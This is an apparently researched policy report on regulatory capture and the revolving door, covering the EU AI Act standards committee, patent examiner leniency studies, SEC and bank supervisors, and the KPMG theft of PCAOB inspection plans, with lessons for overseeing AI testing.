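Companies check their own compliance for most high-risk systems, so the wording of the standard matters a great deal. Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties who took part in standard-setting, said that a company can complete every step a standard prescribes for finding bias in its data, and the harm may still be there. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes him and the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, who agreed that standards focused on process can make an outcome harder to enforce.

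The committee is well behind schedule. The Commission's first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025. A revised request moved it to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In May 2026 the EU amended the Act, partly because the standards were late. Rules for high-risk systems in listed fields now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery from 2 August 2028.

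The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems that developers must run. The Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet asked for any standard on general-purpose models, the part of the Act that O fought over. Instead, it points developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

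### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts. Under their code of conduct, participants are also not supposed to reveal who else attended or who they work for. So Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added some who were named by other participants or on conference pages. It found 143 people.

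Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together making up 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but American multinationals tended to send several people each, with four from Microsoft and four from IBM.

The count relies on what people say about themselves, and the group could not confirm every name. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the total at more than 200, so the sample misses at least 57 people. With a total of exactly 200, companies and consultancies would hold 39 per cent of the places if none of the missing people came from industry, and 68 per cent if all of them did. The 55 per cent figure is therefore plausible but far from exact.

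In the same response, the Commission accepted that industry supplied the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But its later reply to the Ombudsman, dated February 2026, cites a committee questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission did not say how many people had answered. The figures may differ partly because a self-employed consultant could be an "independent" in the questionnaire and a consultant in the campaigners' count.

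The committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of participants. In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC cited their internal rule that working documents should stay within the bodies doing the work. They said that for AI they had gone beyond their usual practice, with a public website and a newsletter on inclusiveness, but they gave no membership figures.

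The number of participants may matter less than who has time to do the work. Votes belong to national delegations, and a multinational with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert described people from seven countries who made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty members follow the work and at most five write the text. Both are unnamed sources in a campaigning report, but there are similar complaints from the industry side. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), whose lead author runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of Germany's AI association, also describe unbalanced participation and influence, and are particularly concerned about start-ups.

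Others also have real influence in the committee. A small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness.

The quality management standard is the best test of industry control so far. According to an unnamed expert, American technology companies pushed the committee to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. The Commission judged it unsuitable because it covers risks to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee spent more than a year going through it line by line and writing its own text, which became EN 18286. Companies outnumbered other participants and had a finished draft, but they did not get the standard they wanted. The delay may still have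 suited some of them.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2025). Two days later, the office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nonetheless asked the Commission for more openness from the bodies writing the standards.

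### What a former official could add

The campaigners had also asked the Commission to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict. The Commission refused because the rules would shut out companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise, so people openly employed by those companies still write the standards.

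A company with four employees on the committee gains little influence over the text by hiring a former official as a fifth. O's case was different because companies have no seat when governments negotiate a law. Someone who knows the ministers and how they bargain can help there in ways an engineer cannot. This is probably why Mistral wanted a former minister in 2023, and it is why the HATVP's conditions focused on access.

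On standards, a former official would be most useful to a company in its dealings with the Commission. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They do not draft or vote, but they explain what the law requires and warn when a draft is likely to fail. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. A former official who had done this work could tell a company which wording the Commission will accept, and how it would probably view a developer that used another method instead of the standard. Such advice is worth more when the standards are complicated, as the regulatory-schooling hypothesis predicts.

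The same officials could also help a future employer while still in office, by being generous in a review or by advising against a request for standards on general-purpose models. There is no evidence that any of them has. Their comments on the February 2025 drafts would be a good place to look for it, since they show what each reviewer objected to before the text was final.

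## Patent examiners and the firms that later hired them

Outsiders cannot tell whether a Commission official reviewed a draft standard leniently, because they don't know who wrote which comment or where each reviewer later worked. The US Patent and Trademark Office publishes nearly all the equivalent information about its own decisions. Its records show which examiner handled an application, which law firm filed it and how it ended, and a separate public list gives the workplace of everyone licensed to file patents for others. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked these records in a study first issued in 2018 and revised in 2024. It is the most direct measurement so far of how officials make technical decisions about firms that later hire them.

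### What an examiner decides

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from making or using an invention. Its breadth depends on its claims, the sentences that define what the inventor owns. The Wright brothers, for example, claimed a whole class of flying machines in which one or more "aeroplanes" (wings) move through the air.

The examiner usually rejects some or all of the claims at first. The applicant then narrows the wording and tries again, often paying further fees. Nearly any application can end in a patent if the applicant accepts narrow enough claims, so applications usually fail because the applicant decides the examiner's terms make the patent not worth pursuing and abandons it. A lenient examiner can therefore grant more patents, accept broader claims, or both.

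Most examiners come straight from university with a degree in the subject they examine, and even junior examiners decide cases more or less alone. A supervisor has to approve their work, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call this mostly a "rubber stamp". Supervisors have their own cases and an incentive to maximise their unit's output, and examiners can hand them a large pile of decisions at the end of a reporting period.

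Inventors mostly hire law firms to deal with the examiner, and even General Electric uses outside firms for most of its filings. The cover sheet on each letter from the patent office lists the examiner and the law firm. The cover sheet for Google's 1998 application on PageRank, its method for ranking web pages, did not mention Google. The examiner therefore knows which law firm she is dealing with, and the firm knows which examiner made the decision. They can also talk by phone or meet, and the office does not require examiners to record these conversations.

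Law firms like to hire former examiners and advertise how many they have. They also pay better than the patent office. In 2024 an examiner with two years' service earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, including bonuses. A patent agent, who needs no law degree, could expect $100,000 or more in most big cities, and a patent attorney could start at up to $160,000.

### How the comparison works

The study covers 1,023,669 applications from late 2001 to the end of 2015, of which 63 per cent ended in a patent. Tabakovic and Wollmann identified the examiners who had left by matching names against archived copies of the list of licensed practitioners. According to Chicago Booth, an early draft covered more than 10,000 examiners, about 1,000 of whom left to become practitioners. Those who left decided 7 per cent of the applications.

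Simply comparing law firms' success rates would be misleading, because firms have different clients and may prepare applications with different care, and some examiners are strict with every applicant. Finnegan Henderson hired 48 examiners, more than any other firm, and won patents on 54 per cent of its applications. Harrity & Harrity hired 11 and won patents on 88 per cent.

Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore asked whether an examiner granted more of her future employer's applications than her own record and the firm's would predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that examiners grant 63 per cent of applications on average. One examiner grants 68 per cent, five points above average, and one law firm succeeds 58 per cent of the time, five points below. The two differences cancel out, so she should grant about 63 per cent of this firm's applications. If she grants 72 per cent and later joins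 the firm, the two records don't explain the extra nine points.

The comparison would still fail if examiners could choose their cases. An examiner could pick the strongest applications from a firm she liked and approve them on their merits, and she would look generous without having lowered the standard. The patent office limits this by sending each application to a small technical unit, called an art unit. One unit handles the mechanical parts of disk drives, while two others handle the signal processing. Tabakovic and Wollmann treat the choice of examiner within a unit as close to random. If that is right, the applications an examiner receives from her future employer should be about as good as the firm's applications that go to her colleagues in the unit.

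### More patents for future employers

Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. Together, these figures give the starting point:

8.5 ÷ 0.126 ≈ 67 and 11.9 ÷ 0.176 ≈ 67.

Examiners who later left for law firms granted about 76 to 79 of every 100 applications from their future employer and about 67 of every 100 from other firms. The second figure is above the general average of 63 because these examiners granted about 4.5 more patents per 100 applications to all applicants.

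| Who decides and who files | Patents per 100 applications |
|---|---|
| All examiners, all firms | 63 |
| Examiner who later leaves, other firms | about 67 |
| Examiner who later leaves, firms in the future employer's postcode | about 72 to 75 |
| Examiner who later leaves, the future employer | about 76 to 79 |

An applicant who happens to draw an examiner its law firm will later hire is about a quarter more likely to get a patent than the average applicant. Examiners who leave are more generous to applicants in general, but Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to treat this as a sign of capture, because people who leave may differ from people who stay in many ways. The better evidence of capture is the extra generosity these examiners show their future employers.

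The lowest estimate, 8.5 points, is the safest because it adjusts for both the examiner's record and the firm's. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to 14 points. When Tabakovic and Wollmann kept only the firms that had hired at least one examiner, which removed about 70 per cent of the applications, the estimates barely changed. We can be fairly confident that examiners favoured future employers, but less confident about how much.

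### Other explanations

Tabakovic and Wollmann's *Effects of Regulatory Capture* (2017), an early draft of the study, reports that law firms made over 90 per cent of the private-sector hires, so admiration for a particular company is an unlikely explanation. But an examiner might still admire a particular law firm.

Leniency towards nearby firms is a better test of whether examiners are seeking jobs, because affection for one firm would not explain it. An examiner who wants to live in Chicago cannot know which firm there will have a vacancy, so she has a reason to please several of them. Tabakovic and Wollmann excluded every application from the firm that eventually hired the examiner and looked at other firms in the same postcode. Examiners granted these firms 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents, or about 4 to 7 percentage points. The increase for firms elsewhere in the same city was 1 to 3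 points, and the smallest of those estimates could be due to chance. The result also suggests that the main estimate is slightly too low, because the "other firms" in that comparison include neighbours that received some of the same leniency.

The leniency also rose and fell with the job market. Law firms and other private employers hired three times as many examiners in good years such as 2005 as in bad years such as 2009. The advantage for future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years. In *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture*, a column summarising the work, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) make the stronger claim that the leniency disappeared during the dot-com bust and the Great Recession. Examiners' personal tastes in law firms would not explain this pattern, because those tastes should not change with the economy.

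This test is less effective against reverse causation, in which good applications lead the examiner and the firm to think well of each other. A firm impressed by an examiner can offer her a job in a year of active hiring but not in a slump. Grants and jobs would then be more closely correlated in good hiring years, even if neither side did the other a favour.

To address reverse causation, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at where examiners had studied, which was settled before they reviewed any applications. Examiners tended to join law firms near their old universities. Those who later left the patent office had also granted more patents to firms closer to those universities, while those who stayed had not. *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes that loyalty to a home city cannot be the cause, because the examiners who stayed would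 have felt it too. However, the examiners who move back may be the ones most attached to the place, and they might favour its firms out of affection as well as career ambition.

The published figures for the university test also seem inconsistent. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the main comparison as limited to examiners who left, but their table lists 952,162 applications for it. Those examiners decided only about 72,000, while examiners who stayed decided almost exactly the larger number. This may be just a labelling error, but the test deserves less weight than the others until someone explains the discrepancy.

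### Broader claims and fewer citations

Examiners also narrowed claims less when the applicant's law firm later hired them. A longer claim usually protects less, because each word can add a condition that a rival product must meet before it infringes. On average, examination added about 65 words to the shortest independent claim (one that stands on its own). Examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words, or roughly a fifth less, when the firm later hired them.

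Tabakovic and Wollmann also counted how many claims the examiner removed. Examiners removed fewer from future employers' applications, but the difference fell from 1.4 claims to 0.4 when the researchers limited the effect of extreme values. They warn that the claims data contain errors they could not correct, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on grants.

Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, the measure of quality Tabakovic and Wollmann used. The average patent in the data had 11.6 citations, so a fall of that size would leave about 8.5 to 9.2. If future employers had simply sent in better applications, their patents should have been at least as good as others, so this is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that the examiners were rewarding merit.

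Citations are a rough measure of patent quality, since a legally sound patent can receive no citations. Tabakovic and Wollmann considered using court rulings that struck down claims, or conflicting decisions by the European and Japanese patent offices, but both were too rare.

Patents granted by examiners who later left had about 6 to 9 per cent more citations overall than patents granted by their colleagues. The examiners who left may therefore have been better than average at their job, except when the applicant was a likely future employer.

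### Whether the allocation was really random

The weakest part of the design is the claim that applications are assigned to examiners at random. Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, tested this claim on 2.7 million applications in 590 art units. They checked whether applications in each narrow technology were spread across a unit's examiners as random assignment would predict. At the strictest threshold they used, about 25 per cent of their tests failed, when only about 1 per cent should have failed under random assignment. Supervisors evidently give related applications to the same examiners, and some told the researchers that they consider an examiner's skills.

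Tests of whether applicants were matched with examiners at random rejected randomness 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Righi and Simcoe got similar results when they used the patent office's customer numbers, which usually identify the law firm or the applicant's own legal department. Some examiners therefore see more of a given law firm's work than they would by chance.

Tabakovic and Wollmann rely on an earlier version of a study in which Righi and Simcoe found no evidence that certain examiners specialise in more important or broader applications. But in the later version, Righi and Simcoe found that importance and breadth were not randomly spread among examiners, although differences in technology explained much of the unevenness.

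Specialisation does not undo the main result, because comparing each examiner with her own record already allows for some being tougher than others. It matters only if her future employer sent her different kinds of applications than other firms did. For example, a law firm's biggest client might work in a narrow field where patents are easy to get and rarely cited. If one examiner handles most of that field and the firm hires her for her knowledge of it, the data would show more grants and fewer citations even if she did the firm no favours.

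But this story does not explain why the advantage grew when firms were hiring, since the field's patents would be just as easy to get in a recession. It also does not explain the leniency towards neighbouring firms, unless they all worked in the same field. Favour towards likely employers is still the best explanation of the results taken together, though the size of the effect is less certain than the published range implies. Righi and Simcoe found less specialisation in computing than in chemistry or biotechnology, so the assumption is safest for the patents closest to AI.

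### What the authors do not claim

Tabakovic and Wollmann do not allege any explicit deals between examiners and firms. They think such deals are very rare, because an examiner only has to avoid annoying people she may soon ask for a job.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the two economists argue that a lenient examiner can still show a law firm the skill in argument it needs. The firm can read her responses to every applicant, so it can judge her ability from cases in which she was tough. She can also show skill while granting a patent, just as an academic referee can list a paper's faults shrewdly and still recommend publishing it. Firms also value experience of the patent office, so leniency may not be their main reason for hiring examiners.

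The economists also say that their results alone do not justify restricting where examiners may work later. Their data cannot show whether a ban would do more good than harm. They worry that a ban would give examiners less reason to work hard, and their column supports this by citing Elisabeth Kempf's research on credit-rating analysts, who work in the private sector. Kempf found that analysts who left for investment banks were more accurate overall, and that their accuracy rose as their chance of being hired by a bank rose.

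They also considered hiding examiners' names from the firms, but thought this would rarely be practical because regulators and firms deal with each other so often. Marginal Revolution favors paying examiners more, which would make leaving less attractive. Higher pay would preserve examiners' incentive to do good work, but the office would have to raise every examiner's pay to influence the minority who leave.

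### How far this carries to AI

The study is most relevant when an official judges one company's product, as an AI tester does and as Fraser Sampson's office did when it certified Facewatch. The money at stake is often greater in AI. Tabakovic and Wollmann argue in the Cato brief that the pay gap for examiners is relatively narrow, so their results probably understate the problem in many other fields.

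Other differences would make favours harder in AI testing. A patent examiner decides alone, while teams usually run AI tests, and a colleague may notice if someone leaves out an awkward result. Another team with access to the same model can also repeat many tests, whereas nobody can rerun a negotiation over the wording of a patent claim.

*Caught in the Revolving Door*, a study of the US Department of Agriculture, is a closer match in one respect, because the department also decides on individual products. Companies got faster approval for new genetically engineered crops in the period just before a regulator left to become their in-house lobbyist. Approval was no faster after the move, which counts against the idea that former officials help through their contacts and expertise. Speed could be a useful measure for AI too, because an agency might be more willing to release the dates on which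 testers received and finished with a model than a full report, which would reveal more about the model.

A researcher with all the records would still need far more decisions than AI testers have made. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8.5-point gap like the one in the patent data would require about 440 decisions on future employers and another 440 on other firms, even with perfectly random allocation. An 11.9-point gap would require about 210 of each. The American testing centre has completed only forty-odd evaluations. A licensing scheme for AI auditors, such as the one in the Obernolte-Trahan draft bill, might eventually produce enough decisions, though probably not for years.

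Another difficulty is that examiners were lenient towards neighbouring firms that might have hired them, as well as the one that did. There are only a few leading AI developers, and a tester might be happy to work for any of them. If she went easy on all of them, comparing developers would not reveal it. The researcher would need developers who could not plausibly hire her, and a consistent way of grading the results. In *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Rozen (2026) reports that when the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework, an official did not immediately say what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results.

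The patent office percentages don't measure how much a future job might change a general rule, which treats every firm the same. Someone drafting a standard also has less reason to favor a possible employer. A law firm can see from each patent office letter which examiner made the decision, but a company reading a finished guideline from dozens of contributors usually can't tell who softened a paragraph. It would have to hear this from someone involved, or assume the named lead author was responsible and hire her.

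## Securities lawyers, bank supervisors and audit regulators

Many officials in financial regulation do work that potential employers can see. A law firm knows which government lawyer beat it in court, because her name is on the court papers and the firm's partners watched her work, whereas a company may never learn who softened a paragraph in a standard. Researchers who followed the careers of financial regulators mostly found that those who left for industry had been at least as tough as those who stayed, which one would not expect from the patent results.

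### SEC lawyers who joined defence firms

deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By July 2011, 196 of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 37 had gone to other kinds of employer, and 103 had joined private law firms.

The researchers used three measures of toughness instead of counting victories, because 93 per cent of the cases ended in a settlement, and a settlement can be harsh or generous. They looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case (the SEC can refer cases to the Justice Department), and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Charging a chief executive takes more evidence, provokes a harder defence and may make an enemy of someone influential.

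Lawyers who later left for law firms had records little different from their colleagues'. They had collected more when a case produced a payment, but they were no more likely to bring in criminal prosecutors or charge the chief executive. The gap was clearer among lawyers whose new firms regularly defended clients against the SEC. The table shows how much tougher the lawyers' records were when their new firm had defended one more of the cases in the data, roughly the difference between a firm with one case and a firm with two.

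| Measure of toughness | Typical value in the data | Difference for a more specialised future employer |
|---|---|---|
| Money collected, where there was any | Median of $84,000 and mean of $5.8 million, counting cases with none | 28 per cent more |
| Criminal proceedings alongside the case | 45 per cent of cases | 6.8 per cent more likely |
| Chief executive charged | 54 per cent of cases | 7.4 per cent more likely |

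This fits the human-capital hypothesis, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The result for chief executives narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and two cases are little experience to count as a specialism.

The design is also weaker than the patent study's. About 60 per cent of the lawyers who left for law firms appear in only one case, so the researchers mostly had to compare lawyers with each other rather than one lawyer's treatment of different firms. As deHaan and colleagues acknowledge, their averages would not reveal whether a lawyer who was tough overall had gone easy on one particular firm.

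They did find some leniency where connections were probably worth most. Among lawyers who left for specialist firms, results were weaker on some measures for those based in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, and for those who joined firms that already employed many SEC alumni. Such a firm may have plenty of technical expertise and want another person with friends at the agency. Che's model includes this choice between expertise and connections, and the same agency could contain both kinds of official.

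The researchers also checked 195 lawyer-case pairs in which they knew the lawyer's earlier career. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms got much the same results as the others. That is mildly reassuring about appointments like Niamh Sweeney's in Ireland, although a trial lawyer has far less power over an agency's priorities than a commissioner.

Critics can fairly object that deHaan and colleagues studied only cases the SEC had already decided to bring, so their results don't prove that the revolving door is harmless. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so more safely by advising against a case. The researchers tested for this indirectly by looking at heavily reported scandals, where the SEC can hardly avoid filing something and a lenient lawyer would have to choose milder charges. Outcomes in those cases were no different. That helps a little, but the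 researchers had no way to study cases that could be dropped without publicity, administrative proceedings (whose records did not name the lawyers) or the writing of rules.

Rachel Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes”*, a response published in the same journal, criticized how the study measured both job incentives and regulatory oversight. Hayes called the study interesting and creative but its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". That seems too harsh. If SEC trial lawyers normally earned later jobs by going easy on defendants, some sign of it should have appeared in the overall results.

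### What former SEC lawyers win for their clients

A lawyer who was strict in office can still be useful to clients afterwards, and researchers can use the SEC's comment letters to measure how useful. The SEC must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. If its staff think a company has disclosed something badly, they send a comment letter, and the company negotiates a response, often through outside lawyers. Companies usually much prefer promising clearer wording in future filings to amending one they have already published.

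In a 2023 paper, which they summarised on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Michael Shen and Samuel Tan examined these negotiations from 2005 to 2016, using data on 1,384 lawyers. They matched negotiations that involved former SEC lawyers with similar ones that did not. Companies with a former SEC lawyer negotiated for longer and exchanged more letters, and their odds of having to amend a filing were about 32 per cent lower.

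Lower odds are not quite the same as a lower chance. Suppose, with an invented starting point, that 20 companies in 100 normally have to amend:

odds = 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25

reduced odds = 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.17

chance = 0.17 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 15 in 100.

So about five in every 100 companies would avoid an amendment. The companies' shares also did 3.9 percentage points better than expected in the period after the letter.

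Lawyers who had recently left the SEC accounted for these results. Shen and Tan take this as a sign that the advantage comes from familiarity with former colleagues. But recent leavers also know best which points the staff currently insist on and which they will drop, so clients may be paying for that knowledge. A cooling-off period would reduce either advantage. Matching can't fully rule out that the companies willing to pay for an experienced lawyer were those with defensible filings.

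Whatever the mechanism, it does not involve favours done in office. An AI developer disputing a draft report with government testers would be in a similar position to these companies, and would gain from hiring someone who used to write such reports, even if that person had been severe.

### Bank supervisors and credit analysts

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied when people move between regulators and industry, using about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for a federal or state bank regulator. They measured how strict each regulator was in each state and year by counting its most severe actions, such as cease-and-desist orders and the withdrawal of a bank's deposit insurance.

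When enforcement is tough, quid pro quo predicts fewer departures for the private sector, whereas regulatory schooling predicts more arrivals and more departures. The researchers found that both arrivals and departures rose, but arrivals rose much more. The pattern also held when they compared states within the same year, so a national recession cannot explain it. They concluded that the results look inconsistent with quid pro quo and consistent with regulatory schooling.

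The evidence against quid pro quo is more convincing than the evidence for schooling. A bank that has just received a cease-and-desist order needs someone who understands it, and would want to hire a supervisor whether the rules were needlessly complicated or sensible. The researchers acknowledge that enforcement does not measure complexity and call this part of their evidence "admittedly naïve". So the distinctive claim of the schooling hypothesis remains untested.

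Totals also don't show which supervisors left, so those who left in strict years might have been the lenient ones. Lucca and colleagues partly answer this by citing Agarwal and others, who found more departures to the private sector among state regulators that had given banks harsher ratings.

Their data also show that bank regulators with more education left sooner. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with only 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. An agency that loses its best-qualified staff this quickly may write worse rules even if nobody favours an employer. Still, supervisors moved to and from the private sector less than half as often as private-sector workers changed jobs.

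Private firms value people with regulatory experience. According to *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, the number of top executives with such experience per financial firm rose by 24 per cent between 2001 and 2015. On average, share prices rose when firms hired these executives, but not when they made other changes among their top three executives.

Credit analysts work for private rating agencies and judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. According to deHaan and colleagues' summary of an early version, these analysts had tended to be tough raters, except in their last year before leaving.

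A late shift toward leniency by one analyst is harder to explain away than a difference between two people, because an analyst who had always admired the company should have been generous from the start. A career average would hide the shift if one lenient year followed several tough ones. deHaan and colleagues looked separately at SEC lawyers' last year in the job, but the leniency they report came from other tests. One reason for the difference from analysts may be that a rating can change in a single year, while a lawsuit passes through many hands over several. For AI, the obvious period to examine is a tester's or drafter's final year in the job.

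### Audit firms that hire their inspectors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the closest parallel in American finance to an AI body that both writes a standard and tests companies against it. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It sets the rules for auditing listed companies and inspects a sample of those audits. It inspects the biggest audit firms every year and publishes the results. A serious deficiency means the auditor signed off on the accounts without enough evidence.

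The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, searched LinkedIn in November 2019 and found that more than 340 employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), about 40 per cent of its staff, had worked for the four largest audit firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. More than 160 people had moved from the PCAOB to those firms, according to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*.

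The PCAOB's chief auditors, who lead the work of setting and interpreting its standards, have also come from or gone to private firms. POGO's *Captured* reports that Thomas Ray held the post after working at KPMG and then returned to KPMG. His successor, Martin Baumann, had spent 33 years at PwC, and the next chief auditor, Megan Zietsman, came from Deloitte. Baumann asked who else the board could hire but people trained in accounting and auditing. *Ex-PCAOB Chief Auditor Hired By Consulting Firm BRG* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that a later chief auditor, Barbara Vanich, joined the consulting firm BRG.

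POGO argues that the PCAOB's rules show the effect of later industry jobs. In 2019 PCAOB staff issued guidance for audit firms that had broken the rules on independence from their clients. In certain circumstances, such a firm could still call itself independent if it and the client's directors agreed that it remained objective. Investor groups said this would deceive the public. The PCAOB also considered making companies change auditors periodically but never did. Both choices suited all audit firms, however, and POGO has no drafts showing who argued for what. The industry also had other ways to influence the rules, since the law reserved two of the board's five seats for accountants.

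#### Better audits or better test-taking

*The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB* (Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera, 2022) found that audit firms hired more former PCAOB staff after bad inspection reports, and that their later reports improved. The study identified 104 people who had moved from inspection work to senior jobs at the 11 largest firms, and compared the moves with data on 2,361 inspections. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, a firm with about 16 deficiencies hired roughly one more former inspector over the next 18 months than a firm with about nine. Firms typically hired only one in that time, so this doubled the number.

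These firms may have become better at auditing, or only better at passing inspections. A former inspector can teach colleagues how to gather evidence properly, but also which files inspectors open first. If she has taken confidential inspection plans with her, she can tell them which audits will be inspected, so they can tidy those up beforehand.

Hendricks and colleagues used timing to test whether the improvement came from stolen plans or from an honest source such as training. Stolen plans should help at once, because they go out of date, whereas training takes time. The improvement came in the year after the hire, not in the same year, which points to training. They also looked at the firms' hires from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules. These hires knew accounting but not inspections, and no improvement followed.

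The comparison shows that former PCAOB staff brought their new firms something specific to the PCAOB, but that could be either skill at auditing or knowledge of the inspection. The firms might also have improved anyway, since a firm often does better after an unusually bad year and will probably take other steps to fix its problems. Firms did not hire from FASB in response to bad inspections, so the FASB hires can't be used to estimate how much of the recovery was due to the former inspectors.

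Evidence from outside the inspections is more helpful here. *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?* (Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex, 2024) found that clients of the hiring firms had to correct their published accounts less often, according to George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?*. Among clients more likely to misstate their accounts, the auditors' opinions on internal controls were also more accurate, and the clients paid higher fees. Practitioners told the researchers that PCAOB staff see many firms' methods, while an audit partner may know only one.

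Inspectors sometimes uncover the errors that lead to corrections, so corrections are not completely independent of inspections. But if a firm had only learned to present its files well, there would be no reason for its opinions on its riskiest clients to become more accurate, so some of the improvement was probably real.

When an AI developer hires a government tester, the same question arises of whether better results reflect real improvement or knowledge of the test. The distinction matters more for AI because a developer can train a model on the test. If the model then does better on the government's evaluation, outsiders would need other evidence of improvement, such as fewer failures in use or better results on tests the former official had never seen.

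### The KPMG leak

KPMG used stolen inspection plans. It failed 54 per cent of its inspections in 2014, and its response included recruiting Brian Sweet, who helped to inspect the firm for the PCAOB. He took confidential files with him when he left the regulator in spring 2015, and his pay rose from about $240,000 to $525,000. Much of this account comes from his testimony, which POGO reported at length. He testified for the prosecution after pleading guilty, so he had reason to help the prosecutors.

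On Sweet's first day, KPMG partners asked him over lunch about the regulator's secret inspection plans. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, the head of the firm's national office, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. On the fourth day, Sweet handed over a list of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Middendorf, however, testified that he had told Sweet to share only what he was allowed to.

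People who hoped to follow Sweet to KPMG kept supplying confidential information. Cynthia Holder, who was still an inspector, told him she would love to work at KPMG and emailed him confidential material. Sweet said she also asked him whether to report a possible problem in a KPMG audit, and they agreed she should not. KPMG hired her later that year. She then got the 2016 and 2017 plans from Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB. In January 2017 Wada sent her his résumé, writing, "I am now trying to sell myself to KPMG." Weeks later, according to the indictment, he read her the full list over the phone.

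The lists were valuable because auditors had 45 days after finishing an audit in which they could change the paperwork without flagging the changes. In 2016 a small group at KPMG secretly rechecked the most important audits on the list. The inspection results improved significantly, and KPMG credited its own quality controls when it spoke to the PCAOB. One recheck found problems so serious that KPMG changed its conclusion about the company's accounts. The leak therefore improved at least one audit, but it also made the inspection results useless as a guide to KPMG's other audits.

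The scheme collapsed in February 2017, when Sweet told an auditor outside the group that the PCAOB would inspect her work. The auditor reported the tip, and KPMG investigated and notified its regulators.

Sweet also gave the most direct account of quid pro quo in any of the financial cases. He testified that another inspector sent him a résumé and then went easy on KPMG in an inspection. The claim rests on Sweet's word, and POGO does not name the inspector. Together with Holder's phone call, however, it describes conduct that the patent researchers could only infer from statistics, and that conduct required no explicit deal.

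However, KPMG hired Sweet mostly for his information. Thomas Whittle, his immediate boss, told him he was most valuable on his first day and would become less valuable over time. Whittle testified that he meant Sweet's knowledge of how the regulator worked. Making Sweet wait a year before joining would have made the list he took from the PCAOB worthless, but it would not have stopped Wada from supplying new ones. The PCAOB already had a one-year rule, but it restricted former staff only from practising before the board, not from working inside an audit firm.

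This makes the hiring studies a little less reassuring. Holder was still getting new plans in the second year after her move, so an improvement that appears after a year's delay could also come from information passed on by a friend who stayed behind.

Information can also leak when no job is in prospect. Jay Hanson, a PCAOB board member, testified that he met KPMG partners privately before their official meetings with the board, and once worked from his own copy of the draft agenda. He denied breaking the ethics code and said he had offered all the firms the same opportunity.

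### What the courts decided

In January 2018 the SEC announced charges against six accountants (*Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, 2018), and prosecutors brought a criminal case. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and David Britt of KPMG pleaded guilty. Middendorf and Wada went to trial, and in March 2019 a jury acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free while they appealed.

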